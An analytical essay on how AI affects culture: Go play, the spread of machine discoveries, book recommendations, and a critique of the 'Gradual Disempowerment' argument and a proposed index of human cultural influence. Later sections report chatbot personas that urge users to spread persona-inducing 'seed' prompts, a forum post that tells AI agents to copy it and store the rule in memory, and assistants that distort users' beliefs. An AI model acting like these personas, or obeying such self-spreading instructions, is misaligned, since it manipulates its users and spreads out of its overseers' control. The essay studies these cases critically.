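*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these fights unresolved at once, as Go engines do, although they still make more mistakes as the number of unresolved fights grows. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the increase began in 2008, when Go programs were much weaker.

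Go players have improved with AI, but their play has not become more varied. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the openings of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI disrupted them only modestly and briefly. Openings have recently become less varied, but over the same period many small circles of players merged into a few large ones, so the internet may be as responsible as AI for the decline.

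### How a machine's discovery can outlast the machine

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep using a machine's strategy once the machine was gone. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. Always taking the highest-scoring link available earned at most 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 points gave access to the links worth 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

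The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first-generation players were programs trained on 1,000 networks. From the second generation on, each person used scores to choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. People knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Of 600 people in the human-only groups, one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy lasted to the final generation in 9 of the 15 groups, even after three generations had learned only from other people. Between 30% and 50% of players in each generation could explain the strategy in writing, so they weren't just repeating moves.

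Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change a culture if it is hard for people to find by themselves, people can learn it, and it has a clear advantage. In their pilot studies, people found the simple strategies without help and couldn't learn the most complicated ones. In a simulation, the machines' strategy didn't catch on when learners picked their teachers at random.

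The researchers designed the task to meet all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how often real discoveries would meet them. Their example of a discovery that people haven't been able to learn is AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Models are getting better at teaching, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that they can now explain their moves in English. But there is no objective score for a new kind of ballad, and the Music Lab experiment showed that a song's popularity is partly luck.

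### Finding the good ones

Although people have no more hours for reading than they had in 2022, defenders of abundance can argue that a reader gains whenever she swaps a so-so mystery for one that suits her better. The economist Timothy Taylor accepts this argument in *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (Conversable Economist, 2026), provided people can easily ignore the poor books.

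That condition gets harder to meet as volume grows. Suppose a shop's software recommends 90% of the good books and, by mistake, 5% of the bad ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New books | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Good books | 10 | 20 |
| Good books recommended | 9 | 18 |
| Bad books recommended | about 50 | about 500 |
| Chance that a recommended book is good | 15% | 3.5% |

Twice as many good books now exist, but a reader has to try about 29 recommendations to find one, up from about 6. To restore the old odds, the recommendation software would have to mistake bad books for good ones only a fifth as often.

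Real recommendation software also learns from readers, and most AI books get few ratings and drop out of view. Ratings protect readers from bad books better than they help them find good ones, because someone has to try a book before rating it. An AI assistant could read every new release, but if it favors machine-written text, as models did in one experiment, it would add its own bias.

Search is the weakest premise, because the case depends on it and the studies of new books can't show whether it is keeping up. Machine discoveries have the narrowest evidence, nearly all of it from games, but the case could do without them. Reimers and Waldfogel measure quality by the number of ratings, so a superb novel that nobody found looks the same as a bad one. Their result for the top 200 could mean that AI has not yet helped anyone write a great book, or that someone has written one but it ranks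 far lower because few readers have found it.

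## The argument that AI-made culture disempowers people

If AI produces better novels, readers might enjoy more books every year while having less and less influence over what kinds of books people write and come across. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument that this will happen. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without an AI takeover or a sudden jump in capabilities.

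Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence states, markets and cultures. People do so deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or write a school curriculum. They also do so unintentionally, because these systems have always needed workers, soldiers, readers and singers, and so have had to keep them alive and reasonably willing. The argument is mostly about this unintentional influence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

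For culture, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Culture has served people partly because it could not spread or survive without them.
2. AI can replace people in making culture, passing it on, choosing it and consuming it.
3. Strong pressures favour that replacement.
4. Once AI systems do this work, selection favours what suits the systems, and culture changes faster.
5. People therefore lose the power to steer culture, and it may stop serving them.

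### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools let Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, but their cultures have little influence in the states they live in. Similarly, people might sing, paint and hold festivals with better tools than ever, while AI systems make most of the culture in circulation and people get their news and stories through AI intermediaries. Some human creators would write mainly to please AI readers.

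The comparison with Indigenous cultures describes the outcome of the AI scenario better than its cause. Indigenous cultures became marginal through epidemics, war, the seizure of land and boarding schools that punished children for speaking their own languages, whereas the AI scenario involves no coercion.

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment "not obviously bad in and of itself". Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the forum post introducing the paper (Kulveit 2025), suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of power could be good from an impartial ethical view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it, but that power went to other people. The comparison applies to AI only if the systems that gain influence have interests that matter morally, or use their influence for people's benefit.

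In absolute disempowerment, people neither understand the dominant culture nor benefit from it. AI systems might exchange stories and symbols faster than anyone could follow, or produce entertainment compelling enough to override people's judgement. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about ideologies hostile to people. Every ideology so far has needed enough living believers to survive, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would disappear if software could keep an ideology going without them.

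### Whether culture has depended on people

The Shakers, a celibate American Christian sect, are an example of this limit. They relied on converts and adopted children for new members, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful now. People still admire Shaker furniture, but a way of life that produced so few new members couldn't last on its appeal alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that any cultural variant has to attract individuals without ruining the communities that hold it.

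One objection is that harmful customs have lasted for centuries. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, crippling many of them, because a girl with bound feet could marry better. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection is far from perfect, and say that harmful customs usually survive by offering some benefit in return. The end of foot-binding also supports their argument, because the custom depended on mothers to do the binding, and they could refuse. In the early twentieth century, families joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and in many places the custom collapsed within a generation.

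The first step is historically plausible, but it is hard to say how strong the protection was, because communities also fail through drought or conquest, whatever their customs. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that the pressures that favour beneficial customs have already weakened. If he is right, AI would speed up a decline that had begun before it.

### Making, passing on, choosing and consuming

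AI's part in making culture is well documented. Before chatbots existed, recommender systems already chose much of what people saw, and millions of people now learn recipes, history and manners from assistants. Kulveit and colleagues stress that AI can also do the thinking, which the printing press and the video camera left to people.

The claim about consuming culture has much less support. AI systems read web pages and compare products, but they normally do so on somebody's behalf. Most plays of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, and a song that no person hears earns no legitimate revenue, so makers have to please people as long as people are the ones paying.

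One reply is that people can keep paying only while they have an income, so the argument about culture depends on a separate argument about jobs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise fairly critical response to the paper, accepts that culture has been limited to forms that keep people economically productive, and that this limit will end once AI makes human labour obsolete. Studies of earnings have so far found no effect on that scale.

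Another reply is that people get many of their wants from culture, though economists usually take consumers' wants as given. If AI systems produced most of the stories a girl heard while growing up, they would partly shape which films she later paid to see. Paying customers would still decide what sells, but they would be a weaker check on culture.

People may also keep wanting culture made by humans. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of the styles, and 556 people chose which version matched each style better. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. GPT-4's passages therefore did nearly 14 percentage points better when they were labelled as human-written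 than when they were labelled as AI-written.

A preference for human-made work could last a long time and still leave that work marginal. Nearly everybody wears factory-made shoes, even though some people pay extra for handmade ones.

### The pressure to hand over

Kulveit and colleagues expect three pressures to favour AI. The most obvious is companionship, since software can offer unlimited patience and affection. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studies a Reddit community of more than 75,000 members who discuss romantic AI companions, mostly ChatGPT, and describes the backlash when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some people are clearly very attached to their companions. In the four-week British trial, though, the extra appeal of a warm model had mostly worn off by the twentieth conversation.

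The second pressure is a lack of what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, the habits of suspicion that societies develop slowly. Most people have learned to delete an email from a supposed foreign prince, but fewer know what to do when a caller uses AI to imitate their daughter's voice and ask for money. The third pressure is network effects. As more culture passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more, until some parts of culture become as hard to take part in without an AI as a court case is without a lawyer.

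Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario leaves out the people who would notice, organise and fight back, although social conflict has redirected many technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The music industry's response to AI supports this view. Within a few years of the first good song generators, record companies had sued their makers, YouTube had stopped paying subscription royalties for fully AI-generated tracks, and Tidal had announced a ban.

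Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one of them replies to critics who trust some other part of society to protect people. An economist may rely on the state, and a political scientist on culture. The reply is that each answer is reasonable alone, but AI reduces the need for people in all of these systems at once. The claim that those who resist will lose is a forecast about competition, and the music cases barely test it, since YouTube gave up very little. A better test would be a company or country that kept people in a cultural role at great expense while its rivals did not.

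### Whether selection favours what suits AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect selection to favour cultural variants that are easy for AI systems to understand or pass on, or that benefit those systems. Their example is Sydney, the Bing persona, but people did most of the selecting in that case.

Experiments in which models choose between texts are more useful. In a study of AI–AI bias, Laurito and colleagues, including Kulveit, found that language models favoured machine-written descriptions. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

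The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so Żatuchin also checked whether each model favours its own writing. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, scientific abstracts and film summaries, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The study could not have reliably detected an advantage below about 3 points.

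A shared taste among models matters because it pushes every writer in the same direction. If each model preferred its own prose, the pressures from rival companies would partly cancel out. The pattern may differ elsewhere, since *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening job applications preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, and that larger models showed a stronger preference.

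The results for fiction were different. Haverals and Martin also gave their Queneau test to 13 AI models, which picked GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels. That fell to 29.8% when it was labelled as AI-written and rose to 64.1% when it was wrongly labelled as human-written. The models were more biased against AI writing than people were. However, they may have recognised Queneau's text from their training, and they were asked which passage matched a style, not which they liked.

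Training also affects whether search models favour human or AI writing. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that tuning these models on human-written passages could make them favour human writing, while tuning them on AI-written passages made most of them favour AI writing. Developers could therefore choose the bias they wanted. If they train on whatever is on the web, search will tend to favour AI text more as the web fills with it.

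There is decent evidence that AI systems sometimes select for AI style. Evidence of selection for what benefits AI systems is much weaker, and comes mostly from unusual online communities. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes reading through hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT. From April 2025, many of these personas talked about spirals and urged their users to post "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and about half worked. The accounts are not a random sample, and Lopez thinks many of the cases were harmless.

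*Persona Parasitology* applies the biology of parasites to these personas. A parasite that spreads through long contact with its host usually does better if the host stays well. Similarly, a persona that depends on daily conversation should do less harm than one that only needs somebody to post its manifesto where future models will learn from it. If AI systems passed such patterns directly to one another, there would be no selection against harming people. The essay predicted that different routes of transmission would produce distinct strains, and that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against the theory. Nobody seems to have checked this systematically yet.

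*Mind Viruses* (2026), the only close study of how ideas spread among AI agents without people, found almost no spread. It examined a post on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, that told agents to write in a particular section, copy the invitation into all their future posts and save the rule in their memory. Seven bots posting at equal rates produced the great majority of the section's posts, and the section soon went quiet when they stopped. The instruction spread at most one step from agent to agent.

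### Whether culture is speeding up

Kulveit and colleagues argue that software could speed up cultural change dangerously, even if people do all the choosing. A lullaby that parents teach their children gets perhaps four chances a century to change, while an app that tests a new version of a video every day gets 365 a year. Software could therefore find the most addictive video or the most persuasive conspiracy theory before anybody has learned to resist it, they say. It could also displace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests.

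The spiral personas went from rare to widespread within a few months, but fads spread that quickly before AI, as the hula hoop did in 1958. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor the later papers that build on their work measure how fast culture is changing, so the claim about speed remains a forecast. Two findings on persuasion also suggest limits to AI's harmful influence. A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely moved opinion, and chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Resistance to harmful ideas might therefore develop faster too.

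### Whether people ever steered culture

Most people have never had much say over their culture. A farmer in 1400 did not choose the doctrines of the Church, and cinemagoers did not vote on Hollywood's Production Code. Guilbeault and colleagues suspect that attempts to engineer culture through AI may also be fundamentally limited, because people and AI influence each other unpredictably. If nobody steers culture, AI can hardly take control of it away from people. Guilbeault and colleagues add that this unpredictability doesn't make all of AI's influence harmful or leave people with no agency.

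This is a good objection to the wording of the fifth step, but it doesn't address the unintended influence. Censors and studio bosses lost control partly because they needed writers, who smuggled things past them, and audiences, who could stay at home. People's power over culture has mostly been the power to withhold full cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues would do better to say that people may lose this power.

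No culture has yet become independent of people. Even Moltbook, the closest example, depended heavily on the owners of its AI agents. The fifth step therefore rests on forecasts that AI will replace people as the audience and that competition will overcome resistance.

### A loss that hides itself

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is the most dangerous area in which to lose influence, because people may not notice the loss. They notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but culture shapes the wants by which they judge it, so a slow drift may feel like just a change of taste. An earlier paper by Sahoo, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), describes societies losing the ability to notice their values eroding as it happens.

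This could make the claim impossible to refute. If people complain about AI culture, they are reporting a loss, and if they are content, the loss has kept them from noticing it. The claim fits both outcomes, so it predicts neither. It also doesn't explain how Sahoo noticed the loss.

A weaker version of the argument, that satisfaction is poor evidence that a culture serves people, can be tested. AI doesn't reach everyone at once, so if it changes what people want, heavy users should come to judge things differently from similar people who use it little. People who give it up for six months should be surprised by some of their old choices. If careful experiments found neither effect, the claim would be hard to defend.

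*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test so far. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, making their moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and these came up in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The tools looked for the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

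In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as Sahoo would predict. But some users who had sent messages that the AI wrote for them later noticed the loss and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues don't know why.

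In the randomised writing trial, heavy users of AI noticed that their essays were less their own and didn't mind. The change wasn't concealed from them, but complaints cannot be relied on to stop changes that people notice and accept. People in both studies could also remember what they were like before AI. A generation that grew up with AI could not, though it would have old books and grandparents to compare with.

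### Sahoo's index of human influence

Sahoo doubts that people will notice the loss, so the paper proposes measuring it with a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. The paper illustrates the index with an invented country.

The production score is 1 minus the weighted average of AI's share of attention across kinds of culture. Suppose music and video each count for 40% and books for 20%, and AI has 2% of the attention in music, 30% in video and 10% in books. The weighted average is 14.8%, so the score is about 0.85.

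The selection score is the share of decisions about what to show that people meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach. For example, people might oversee 5% of the decisions at a video app with 60% of the reach, all of the decisions at a broadcaster with 30%, and 90% of the decisions at bookshops with 10%. The score would be 0.42.

The participation score is the share of social time that people spend with one another. If they spend 95 minutes a day with one another and 5 with AI, the score is 0.95.

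The diversity score is the variety of AI-made work divided by the variety of human work. Sahoo measures variety by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the style of a work picked at random. If human songs are divided equally among eight styles, their entropy is 3. If half of AI songs are in one style and a quarter are in each of two others, their entropy is 1.5, so the score is 0.5.

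| | Score | Equal weights | Weights favouring production and participation | Weights favouring selection and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.85 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Selection | 0.42 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Participation | 0.95 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Index | | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The same country scores anywhere from 0.55 to 0.81, depending on the weights. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies in each country to set the weights, so that experts don't impose their own values. That is fair, but it makes scores hard to compare between countries, which is a problem for the global dashboard Sahoo also wants. It also conflicts with the claim about concealment, because if AI had already changed what people want, they might choose weights that made the change look harmless.

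Averaging can also hide a very low score. With equal weights, a country in which software made every decision about what to show could still score 0.75. Sahoo therefore adds a rule that regulators must investigate if any one score falls by more than a set number of points within a year. But if the limit were 5 points, a score could fall by 4 points a year, from 0.85 to 0.45 over ten years, without triggering an investigation. The rule is meant to detect gradual loss but would miss this decline, although Sahoo's separate warning levels might catch it.

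The diversity score can rise because human culture has become less diverse. If human songwriters in the invented country went from using eight styles to three, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.95, even though AI songs were no more varied than before. Sahoo would require AI systems to keep this score above a minimum, and acknowledges that the assemblies would have to reset that minimum if AI made human culture less diverse.

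The index also doesn't measure which people have influence. In the Soviet Union of 1951, people wrote every film, officials approved every release and nobody talked to chatbots, so the country would get the highest score for production, selection and participation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any measure of human influence involves value judgements about which kinds matter and whose interests count. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A score of 0.55 could describe a country whose people could recover their influence next year or one whose people never will.

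### Sahoo's assemblies

The index is the first part of a larger plan, which also includes assemblies of people chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions. Legal standards would let communities keep their material out of AI training, require companies to share revenue with human creators, and ban AI companions designed to exploit loneliness. An international body would coordinate the rules, with votes weighted by cultural diversity instead of wealth.

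Sahoo would require approval for each new kind of cultural AI before its release, in order to act before people's wants have changed. Sahoo offers a proof that a new kind of application causes no disempowerment while it awaits approval. This is true because nobody can use the application during that time. Recommender systems have been in use for decades, so approval before release comes too late for them. The delay would also block good uses. The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, and Gemini's illustrated bedtime stories might have had to wait for one.

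Kulveit and colleagues warn of a more serious danger, that a state protecting people from AI culture would become the judge of which culture is acceptable, and would gain power over its citizens just as it comes to depend on them less. Sahoo's assemblies are meant to keep officials from holding that power, but Sahoo admits that organised interests could capture the assemblies.

Sahoo also admits that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture, which would lower its score. If a town voted to have AI write all the songs for its summer festival, Sahoo would accept the choice as long as the town could still reverse it.
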